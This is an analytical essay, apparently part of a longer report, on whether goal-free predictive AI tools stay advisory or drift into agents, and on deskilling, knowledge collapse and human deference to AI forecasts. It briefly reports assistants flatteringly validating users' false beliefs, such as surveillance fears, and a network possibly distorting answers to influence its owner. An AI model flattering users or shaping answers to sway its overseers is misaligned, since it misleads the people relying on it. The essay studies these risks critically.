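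I think the two sides are mostly describing different things, one the network and the other the whole system that uses it. We can use the training signal to judge whether the network is likely to distort its answers to influence its owner, but not to predict how it will behave once someone adds the instruction to play the best move. The opponent loses whether or not the network has a goal. Similarly, whether the model that predicts renewals has a goal matters less to a tenant than whether the whole system raises the rent.

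### From tool AI to agents

The idea of keeping AI as a tool is older than LawZero. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute, a nonprofit that hoped to make a superintelligent agent safe by giving it the right goals. He argued that the institute had neglected a safer option, a tool that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

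In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the result for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's tool is therefore the chair scaffold with step four replaced by a printout. Unlike LawZero's predictor, it already has a quantity to maximise. The institute's answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classed such systems as "planning Oracles", which seems fair.

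Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that people that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. But he expected users to give a tool more autonomy in collecting data over time by skipping human review of some steps once they had proved reliable, which is a small and sensible version of the drift his critics expected.

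*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same question, points out that anyone who asks an AI tool for the best plan has an unusually powerful resource in the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this without having any goals. The furniture company could ask its predictor how likely it is to meet its profit target if managers approve each order, and how likely if the scaffold sends orders directly. If the accurate answers are 60 and 70 per cent, the company has good reason to stop requiring managers' approval.

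Gwern Branwen made the economic case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose an analysis takes ten hours and a manager's review takes one. If AI shortens the analysis to a minute, the whole process takes 61 minutes, 60 of them spent on review, so the only way to go much faster is to cut the review.

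Branwen's best historical example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to the essay, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people had little left to do except prepare openings.

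The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Since an agent can always decline to act, the best possible agent with enough training can do at least as well as any tool, but that doesn't establish how large the advantage is on a real budget. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor's probabilities can also be used to design experiments, without training an agent by reward. The economic argument has exceptions too. Most people who ask for directions would be happy if a car took them there, but a couple choosing a school for their daughter may want to decide for themselves.

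Branwen's essay has held up well as a forecast of what companies would build. As of late 2026, developers sell the leading models as agents, and customers use them that way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the shift to business sense and user demand. The shift is strong evidence of what firms do when they are free to choose, but weaker evidence that goal-free tools can't compete, since nobody has yet offered customers a goal-free tool as capable as these agents.

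### Keeping advice as advice

LawZero has proposed limits on access that might slow the conversion of predictors into agents. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public service might be safe if users could ask only factual questions and could not ask how an agent would behave. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions, along with any whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

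These limits would make it harder to borrow an expert's plan, but they probably wouldn't stop the warehouse scaffold. It requests forecasts of how many chairs customers will want after each possible order, rather than a prediction of what a good manager would order, and then uses the company's formula to choose an order. A strict ban on questions about agents would cover these forecasts, since customers are agents, but it would also rule out the finance ministry's employment forecasts. It could even rule out one of LawZero's own sample questions, whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions.

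The service's operator also can't easily tell whether a person or a scaffold is reading the answers. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the operator would have to notice that three questions differed only in the size of the order. Even then, an official comparing three taxes would send much the same pattern of questions as a scaffold about to act on the answers.

LawZero does not propose to ban scaffolds. To the worry that agents would outcompete a pure predictor, Bengio and colleagues answer that developers can put the agency in code that people can inspect, and have the honest predictor check each action for harm. Every choice made outside the predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. Their examples concern accuracy and safety, not profit. The check also needs a safe default for when it blocks an action. In the warehouse, ordering nothing would soon empty the shelves,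 so the default might be to repeat last week's order.

This could make agents considerably safer, but agents would still be acting, under supervision, and people would have influence mainly through the objectives and limits they set. Restricting AI to advice would require a further rule against connecting predictors to actions, at least for some kinds of decisions. Limits on a public service would not bind a company or army with its own copy of the predictor. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone might turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military or economic gain, and calls for security measures and law as well as technical safeguards.

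Without such a rule, using tools only for advice is probably a passing stage. It would last longest where approval takes a person little time or where people want to make the choice themselves. The stage would still matter, because a company that switches to agents after ten years of advice must rely on whatever staff and skills it has left. With such a rule, the stage could last for generations, but the rule would have to cover more than who gives final approval, because a buyer who approves every order without reading it is only carrying out step four by hand.

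## How unused skills and knowledge are lost

After a few years of letting the software send orders she hasn't read, the timber buyer at the furniture company might find it hard to fill one in herself. Her assistant, who joined after the software arrived, never learned how. The company has also dropped its training course for buyers because its managers expect software to do the whole job soon.

Deskilling covers both the buyer and her assistant, since a tool now does the work that would have exercised their ability. Medical writers often use the word only for people like the buyer and call the assistant's problem never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits this distinction to Berzin and Topol, who add a third term, mis-skilling, for bad habits learned from a tool's errors. Accurate tools would largely avoid mis-skilling, but they could still cause the other two.

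The cancelled course is an example of anticipatory disinvestment, one of the four pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If training a buyer costs $60,000 and makes the buyer worth an extra $12,000 a year, the training pays for itself after five years. Managers who expect software to take over the job in four years will train nobody, even if the software turns out to be ten years away. Kulveit and colleagues expect the money to go into AI instead, which brings the automation closer. They give no figures for how much training has already disappeared this way.

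### Practice and forgetting

A simple model shows how much practice it takes to keep a skill. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and changes each year as follows:

next year's skill = (1 − d) × skill + g × u × (1 − skill)

Here d is the share of skill that people forget in a year, g is how quickly unaided work teaches them, and u is the share of their work that they do unaided. Skill stops changing when learning balances forgetting, which happens at

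g × u / (d + g × u)

With d = 0.1 and g = 0.3, which are illustrative values and not estimates, skill settles at 0.75 when people do all their work unaided. The first cuts in practice reduce this level only a little, to 0.60 when people do half their work unaided, but it falls to about 0.23 when they do a tenth.

The losses also take time to show. Five years after the company hands nine-tenths of the ordering to software, the buyer's skill has fallen from 0.75 to 0.49. An assistant who started in the year of the handover has reached only 0.12, compared with the 0.69 she would have reached by doing all the work herself. The company may not notice much until the buyer retires.

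In the model, people learn nothing from work they do with a tool, and if they do a tenth of their work unaided, their skill settles at 0.23. If aided work taught them a third as much as unaided work, their skill would settle at 0.55. How much skill people keep therefore depends heavily on what they do while the tool is helping them.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen, but the doctor still decides what to do about them, so the software is fairly close to a goal-free tool.

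Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and counted only the examinations in which doctors worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards. It gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

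The decline also seems too fast for ordinary forgetting, since doctors who lost a fifth of their skill every three months would have only about 40 per cent left after a year. A change in attention seems more likely. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Doctors who got used to that might search less widely when the software is off.

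*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
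|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the starting odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest loss but excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two teams counted different types of growths.

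Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when their unaided rate fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Most workplaces will keep their tools, though, so their situation will be closer to that of the Polish centres. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the third, which could have hidden a loss.

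A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after the software arrived, and the doctors who were already best at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal". Three years of practice could hide a loss in this study too, but lasting deskilling among experienced doctors now looks less likely than the Polish figures alone suggested.

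### Programmers learning something new

In a randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half of them could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and didn't finish significantly faster. (The paper gives the gap as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent.) The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people who worked without the assistant had run into more errors. The median programmer met three errors without the assistant and one with it.

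The averages hide large differences between people. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the group that had the assistant and identified six ways people used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
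| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

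The assistant in the trial was not a goal-free tool, but the loss seems to come from skipping practice, which people could do with any tool that gives good answers. The bigger limitation is that the trial lasted about an hour and tested what people had learned that day, so it doesn't show how a programmer turns out after ten years.

The pilot studies suggest that telling people to practise without AI is not enough to make them do it. In the first, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stronger warnings. The participants were paid online workers with a strong incentive to finish quickly, but many employees have the same incentive.

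Working with a tool can also help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with polyp-detecting software did better than those who had trained conventionally. The study was very small and relied on past records, but the result makes sense, because software that points out a missed polyp shows a trainee what to look for next time. A beginner who is given a finished program, by contrast, may have nothing left to work out.

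### When good advice shrinks shared knowledge

When people learn, they often add to what others can learn. A programmer who solves a rare fault and posts the solution online may help thousands of other people. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge when everyone gets good personal advice. The paper calls the adviser "agentic AI", but in its equations the adviser only gives each person an accurate and unbiased signal about their own situation, so the model fits tools without goals very well.

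Everyone in the model has to estimate two things. One is general and the same for all, such as how a disease works. The other is particular to them, such as the condition of the patient in front of them. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate. X is the precision of the general knowledge that the community shares. Y is the precision of one person's knowledge of their own case:

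Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

Here Y₀ is what the person knows at the start, e is the effort they put into learning, λ is how much that effort reveals, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The person chooses e to make this as large as possible:

U = G(X) × [a + b × G(Y)] − e^α / α

*G* is the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. General knowledge by itself is worth *a*, and also knowing the particulars adds *b*. Particulars without general knowledge are worth nothing. The last term is the burden of effort, where *α* is greater than 1.

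More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because it makes the particulars useful. Better advice makes effort less worthwhile, because the AI has already supplied much of what the effort would reveal. Effort also adds to general knowledge, but each person's contribution is so small that they ignore it. From one period to the next, the shared stock changes as follows:

X(next) = 1 / [1 / (X + kE) + D]

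E is the community's total effort, k is how much that effort adds to general knowledge, and D is how much the world changes in a period, which makes old knowledge less useful. If X is 2 and D is 0.25, the community has to add 2 units of precision every period to keep X at 2. If it adds only 1, X falls to about 1.7. Effort is then less worthwhile, so people put in less, and X falls again.

Whether knowledge recovers from such a fall depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the return to it falls by 1 per cent. Knowledge can recover if ε is below 4, because when X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. People cut their effort to a half if ε = 2, so knowledge can recover, but to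 an eighth if ε = 6, so knowledge keeps falling.

When ε is below 4, more accurate advice lowers the shared stock of knowledge, but the stock settles at a positive level. When ε is above 4, the stock can settle either at a high level or at zero, with a tipping point in between. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, the high level no longer exists and every community's stock ends at zero, an outcome Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. They also find that people's long-run welfare eventually falls as advice becomes more accurate.

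Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that this result depends on an elasticity that the paper behind it does not estimate. An elasticity above 4 is high because a 10 per cent fall in the return to learning would then cut effort by more than a third. According to *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the model, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training. Hobbies and household finance have no mandatory training to prevent a complete loss.

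The main field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi note that the discussions might have moved to places researchers can't see. Programmers might also be spending the time they save on harder problems, and so adding more to shared knowledge than before.

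In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Its people live for one period and inherit only the public stock of knowledge, so nobody learns from a grandparent or an older colleague. Adding older people could make knowledge more durable, but only if younger people still spend time with them. In a model by Enrique Ide (2025), firms that automate entry-level work can reduce long-term growth because novices no longer learn unwritten knowledge by working beside experts.

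The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in mathematics, where software can check an AI's proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI does add general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge never reaches zero, although better personal advice still lowers it.

The claim that advice is useless to someone without general knowledge is less convincing, because a patient can take the right pill without knowing any medicine. If tools become good enough to guide most decisions this way, people could keep making excellent decisions while understanding less and less. The predicted fall in welfare might then never come, though people might no longer be in control.

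### Which skills people need to stay in control

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with AI assistants, points out that losing a skill does not always mean losing power. For example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are no less empowered than before. By the study's definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values, or act on those values.

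A sailor who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still decide which harbour she wants to reach. But an official who no longer understands how taxes affect employment may find it hard to say what she wants from a tax, beyond a good score on whatever the forecast measures.

The definition also covers only one person in one situation, but a skill that no individual misses can still matter to a country. If none of a country's ships could navigate without GPS, the country would have to accept the terms of whoever ran the satellites.

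People can probably let most skills go, as an individual sailor can with celestial navigation, but they need to keep the ability to judge advice. Anthropic, the AI company behind the programming trial, writes that people will still need skills to catch errors, guide output and oversee AI. Accurate tools make few errors, but someone still has to notice when a correct forecast answers the wrong question, and that takes some understanding of the subject.

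People also need to be able to run essential services without the tools, though they may not need to run them very well. A ministry that can write a rough budget by itself is free to reject its forecasting system, even if it never does. A hospital whose doctors find adenomas in 22 per cent of examinations instead of 28 will miss some cancers, but it can still treat patients.

A society can get by with very few people who have a skill as long as they can teach it, but once the last of them retires, the skill is much harder to recover.

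### What it costs to get a skill back

In the skill model, a buyer regains skill faster than she loses it. If her skill has settled at 0.23, it returns to 0.44 after a year of fully unaided work and to 0.64 after three. Few companies would do this unless they had to, because in the meantime they would depend on someone who starts with less than a third of her former skill while their competitors use excellent software.

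People may be able to relearn how to order timber by practising, but not how to perform surgery. When a skill has to be taught, recovery depends on how many experts are left. If each expert can train four others in five years, the number of experts grows fivefold in that time. A country that needs 1,000 experts and has 100 left will have enough within ten years. With ten left it takes 15 years, and with only one it takes 25. With none, people have to rediscover the skill from books and failed attempts, if they can.

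The model of shared knowledge also has a point of no return when people's effort responds strongly to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues propose rescuing a community whose knowledge is near collapse by suspending the AI's advice until people have rebuilt their shared stock of knowledge, then allowing it back with a permanent cap on its accuracy. This works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that would apply without any AI. Below it, even a complete ban doesn't bring the knowledge back. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool what they know. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

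It would probably cost a company less to keep only a few people in practice. If ten buyers do a tenth of their combined work unaided and share that work equally, each one's skill settles at 0.23. If one buyer instead does all her work unaided and the others do none, her skill stays at 0.75 and theirs eventually falls to zero. The average is lower, but the company keeps someone who can judge the software's advice and teach the others.

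A country could preserve skills by paying small groups of doctors, economists and engineers to work without AI. Individual firms would have little reason to pay for this, since most of the benefit would go to others. The arrangement would also give these few people a lot of influence, because everyone else would have to trust their judgment of whether the AI tools' advice was any good.

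## How people come to rely on forecasts they cannot check

Suppose one official in the finance ministry still makes her own forecasts. Her estimates of how many jobs a tax will cost are typically out by about 3,000, while the forecasting system's are out by about 1,000. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and her errors have nothing to do with the system's. Her best estimate is then a weighted average of the two, in which the tool's weight is

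w = V_h / (V_h + V_t)

Here V_h is the variance of the human's errors (the average of their squares) and V_t is the variance of the tool's. With errors measured in thousands of jobs, V_h is 9 and V_t is 1, so the tool's forecast gets a weight of 0.9. If the official expects the tax to eliminate 14,000 jobs and the tool's forecast is 20,000, she should settle on 19,400.

At this stage her opinion still improves the forecast a little, since the average has a variance of 0.9, compared with 1 for the tool alone. But if the tool's variance falls to 0.1, its weight rises to 0.989, and her opinion moves a forecast of 20,000 jobs by only 66, which hardly justifies spending a morning on it.

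The formula also assumes that her errors are independent of the tool's. If she has learned much of what she knows from the tool's earlier forecasts, she will tend to make some of the same mistakes, and the formula will give her opinion too much weight. With error variances of 9 for her and 1 for the tool, a correlation of one third between their errors is enough to reduce the best weight on her opinion to zero.

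So she and her colleagues are right to defer to the tool about the facts, but not about which tax they should want.

Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else for a claim one cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a case in which person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has no such evidence but has good reason to think that A does. B may be unable to gather A's evidence or even to understand it. Hardwig argued that B should defer to A anyway, because an opinion B formed alone would be cruder and less reliable. B can ask other experts whether A is competent, but then B depends on them as well.

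His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 more, and one of the groups that analysed the data spent another 60. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig allowed laymen one important reason not to defer to an expert, which is that the expert may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. A consequence-invariant predictor has no stake in its answers. So if LawZero's design works, it will also remove the best reason an ordinary person has for resisting an expert.

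### Forecasts that never come due

The official needs to know the tool's variance to decide how much weight to give its forecasts, and she can learn it only by comparing past forecasts with what happened. For weather this takes days, but *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast real events, includes questions that take from a week to ten years to resolve. While a question from a forecasting platform is still open, the test scores answers by how close they are to the latest average of human forecasts. This is a sensible stopgap, but it measures agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy.

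There is even less evidence for checking forecasts about major policies. Suppose the ministry adopts one tax reform a year, and each year the tool gives an 80 per cent probability that employment will stay within a certain range. After ten years, employment has stayed within the range eight times, which matches the forecasts. But if the true probability had been only 60 per cent each year, there would still have been about a one in six chance of employment staying within the range at least eight times.

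A long record of short-term forecasts is only a limited guide to how accurate a forecasting tool's long-term forecasts will be. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), AI models forecast the course of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Averaged over nine models, the error on numerical questions was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. A ministry may be making a mistake if it trusts a tool's 20-year forecasts because the quarterly ones are excellent.

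Forecasts about options that were never tried usually can't be checked. Suppose an AI tool predicts that one tax would eliminate 5,000 jobs and another 20,000, and a ministry adopts the first. A year later the ministry can find out roughly how many jobs the first tax eliminated, but it can't do the same for the second. If the ministry always picks the option with the best forecast, it will mostly discover cases where the tool underestimated a tax's harm. When the tool overestimates the harm, the ministry is likely to reject the tax and never learn of the mistake.

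Scoring rules have the same limitation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that ordinary scoring rules, applied to forecasts of each action's outcome, reward accuracy only for the action somebody takes. The forecast for the rejected tax would therefore not affect the score.

Simulation gets around this by running history twice. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on from there, so that they can score forecasts of what the change would do. They warn that skill at a simplified game against rule-following opponents may not carry over to the real world. A government can do something similar by introducing a tax in randomly chosen districts and comparing them with the rest. That would work for a tax on parking, but a country can't join a currency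 union in half its districts. (Even a forecast that does come due can be hard to judge, because people who act on it may help to make it come true.)

### Second opinions from other tools

If the ministry can't check a forecast against events, it could buy a second tool and see whether the two agree. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

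p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers, both accept 2.1 per cent, which is four times as many.

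In a test of 15 models on five sets of claims, pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. When each model's opinion was inferred from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between the models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

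Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could take it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time. That figure may make the models look worse than they were, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

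In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. The problem does not seem to shrink as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

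Those are ordinary language models, but LawZero's design gives a stronger reason to expect shared errors. Its predictor is meant to give the probabilities that follow from a fixed body of data and a set of starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues accept that these probabilities can be mistaken when the data are thin or the assumptions are bad. Two perfect predictors built from the same data and assumptions would agree on every question, including the ones they got wrong, so the second would be useless as a check. The ministry would need a tool with different data or assumptions to get a second opinion.

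People who cannot check a tool's forecasts can still test it for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and then whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and a person can see this without knowing any arithmetic. But a model that answers no to the first and yes to the second passes the test, even though both answers are wrong. A well-made tool would seldom contradict itself, so this test would rarely catch errors in the tools that people have most reason to use.

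None of these checks covers the choice of questions. At first the officials ask about taxes they have thought of themselves. Later one of them asks which taxes are worth considering, gets a list of twelve with an accurate forecast for each, and considers no others. LawZero's design already includes an "Explainer" that proposes statements relevant to a query for the predictor to assess, and it could grow into suggesting options in this way. The Explainer should make the forecasts better, and all twelve suggestions might be good. But relevance depends on what somebody wants, and a list drawn up to protect employment may leave out a tax that would have cleaned the rivers. Unlike a wrong forecast, which may eventually show up in the employment figures, a missing question won't show up anywhere. The ministry could ask unions and town councils what they would like to know, which would help as long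 as they didn't get their questions from the same tool.

### Experts, instruments and tools

On the benign view, relying on forecasts one cannot check is nothing new. Patients take drugs whose trials they could not assess, and pilots land in fog by trusting their instruments. Ministers relied on economists' models long before AI, though few of them could have solved the equations. Hardwig argues that people in complex societies hold better beliefs because they depend on one another. People do not usually think that relying on physicists puts physicists in charge. On this view, a tool that is more accurate than economists, and whose forecasts are not biased by career interests, seems better to depend on.

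LawZero's predictor might reduce dependence, because it could return the statements behind an answer along with the probability, and an official could then look for the step she doubted. She could also ask fifty naive questions in an evening, more than most professors would be willing to answer.

How far the comparison with experts holds depends on what we compare.

| | Human experts | A few widely used tools |
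|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands, in many institutions | Perhaps three or four suppliers |
| Independence | Partial: similar textbooks, but different careers and opinions | Low if they share data and methods |
| Accountability | Can lose a licence, a job or a reputation | Only the supplier can pay damages or lose customers |
| Track record | Often patchy, with few forecasts written down | Long and exact, for questions that resolve |

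Tools do best on track record, because a supplier can test a tool on ten thousand forecasts and hardly any economist has made that many. Experts are more independent of one another than tools are, though by less than one might expect. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three sets of questions.

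Losing independent forecasts matters even when the shared tool is more accurate. Suppose a hundred ministries each rely on their own economists, who independently get 5 per cent of major forecasts wrong. On a typical question, about five ministries make a mistake, and the other 95 can show them what they should have done. If they all switch to one tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they make far fewer mistakes overall, but on about one question in a hundred they all make the same mistake, and no ministry has got it right for the others to learn from.

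The comparison with instruments is also weaker than it looks, because an engineer can test an altimeter at a known height, but nobody can check a forecast of a tax's effects if no country has adopted the tax.

Hardwig also insisted that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics example, it ends with people who can question each other's part of the work. If a predictor does the analysis, the chain may not end with a person, especially once the people who could follow the reasoning have retired or lost the skill. So the benign view is convincing for questions that resolve quickly, but much less convincing for those on which a government most wants advice.

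### Deference in everyday conversations

Most of what we know about how people defer to AI outside the laboratory comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which covered 1.5 million consumer conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Anthropic's researchers and their colleagues used AI classifiers to look for three ways a conversation could distort a person's life. The user could come away with false beliefs (reality distortion), hand moral judgements to the assistant (value judgement distortion), or hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write to a partner (action distortion). People also rated a sample of the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of the classifiers' ratings were within one severity level of theirs.

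Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

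The study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Other possible explanations are that different people started leaving ratings or that users grew more willing to confide. For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential.

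All these figures are for conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. Signs that a conversation had done so were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't usually come back to tell the assistant. The researchers saw single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time, and they could only guess at what each person valued.

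For tools without goals, the causes matter more than the totals. Reality distortion came mostly from flattering validation, in which the assistant agreed, for example, with users who believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. It rarely invented false claims outright. Training on users' approval is a likely cause, given how much users liked these conversations, but the study's test of this was inconclusive. A preference model, a program that scores answers during training, chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 risky prompts. Its choices did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

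A consequence-invariant predictor should not flatter in this way, because it is not trained on users' approval. Its data also record most statements as claims that somebody made, not as facts. It would treat "My neighbours are spying on me" as evidence that a person believes this, and would estimate separately whether it was true.

Users contribute more to the other two kinds of distortion. In the conversations about moral judgements, nearly everyone asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few argued with the answer. Others asked for complete messages and sent them unchanged. A predictor would give them probabilities instead of verdicts and scripts, but people could still use it for the same purpose. A man could write five messages to his girlfriend, ask which she would be most likely to answer warmly, and send that one. If the tool was accurate, he would probably be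 pleased with the result and ask again. He would also be less likely to express regret, which is one of the signs the study used to detect harm.

This division isn't entirely clean. The assistants gave confident verdicts and seldom asked what users valued, which may have encouraged people to come back. People's habit of asking could well persist with a predictor, but only an experiment with a less obliging assistant would show how much.

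### Experiments on following advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answers were correct and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than the people working alone.

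Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". It looks foolish when half the answers are wrong, but much less so when the tool is accurate. The people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones. If they kept those habits with a tool that was wrong 1 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject about 2 of the 10 wrong ones and 72 of the 990 right ones. About 97 per cent of their rejections would be mistakes, so they would do better to accept every answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, accepts that such surrender is not always harmful.

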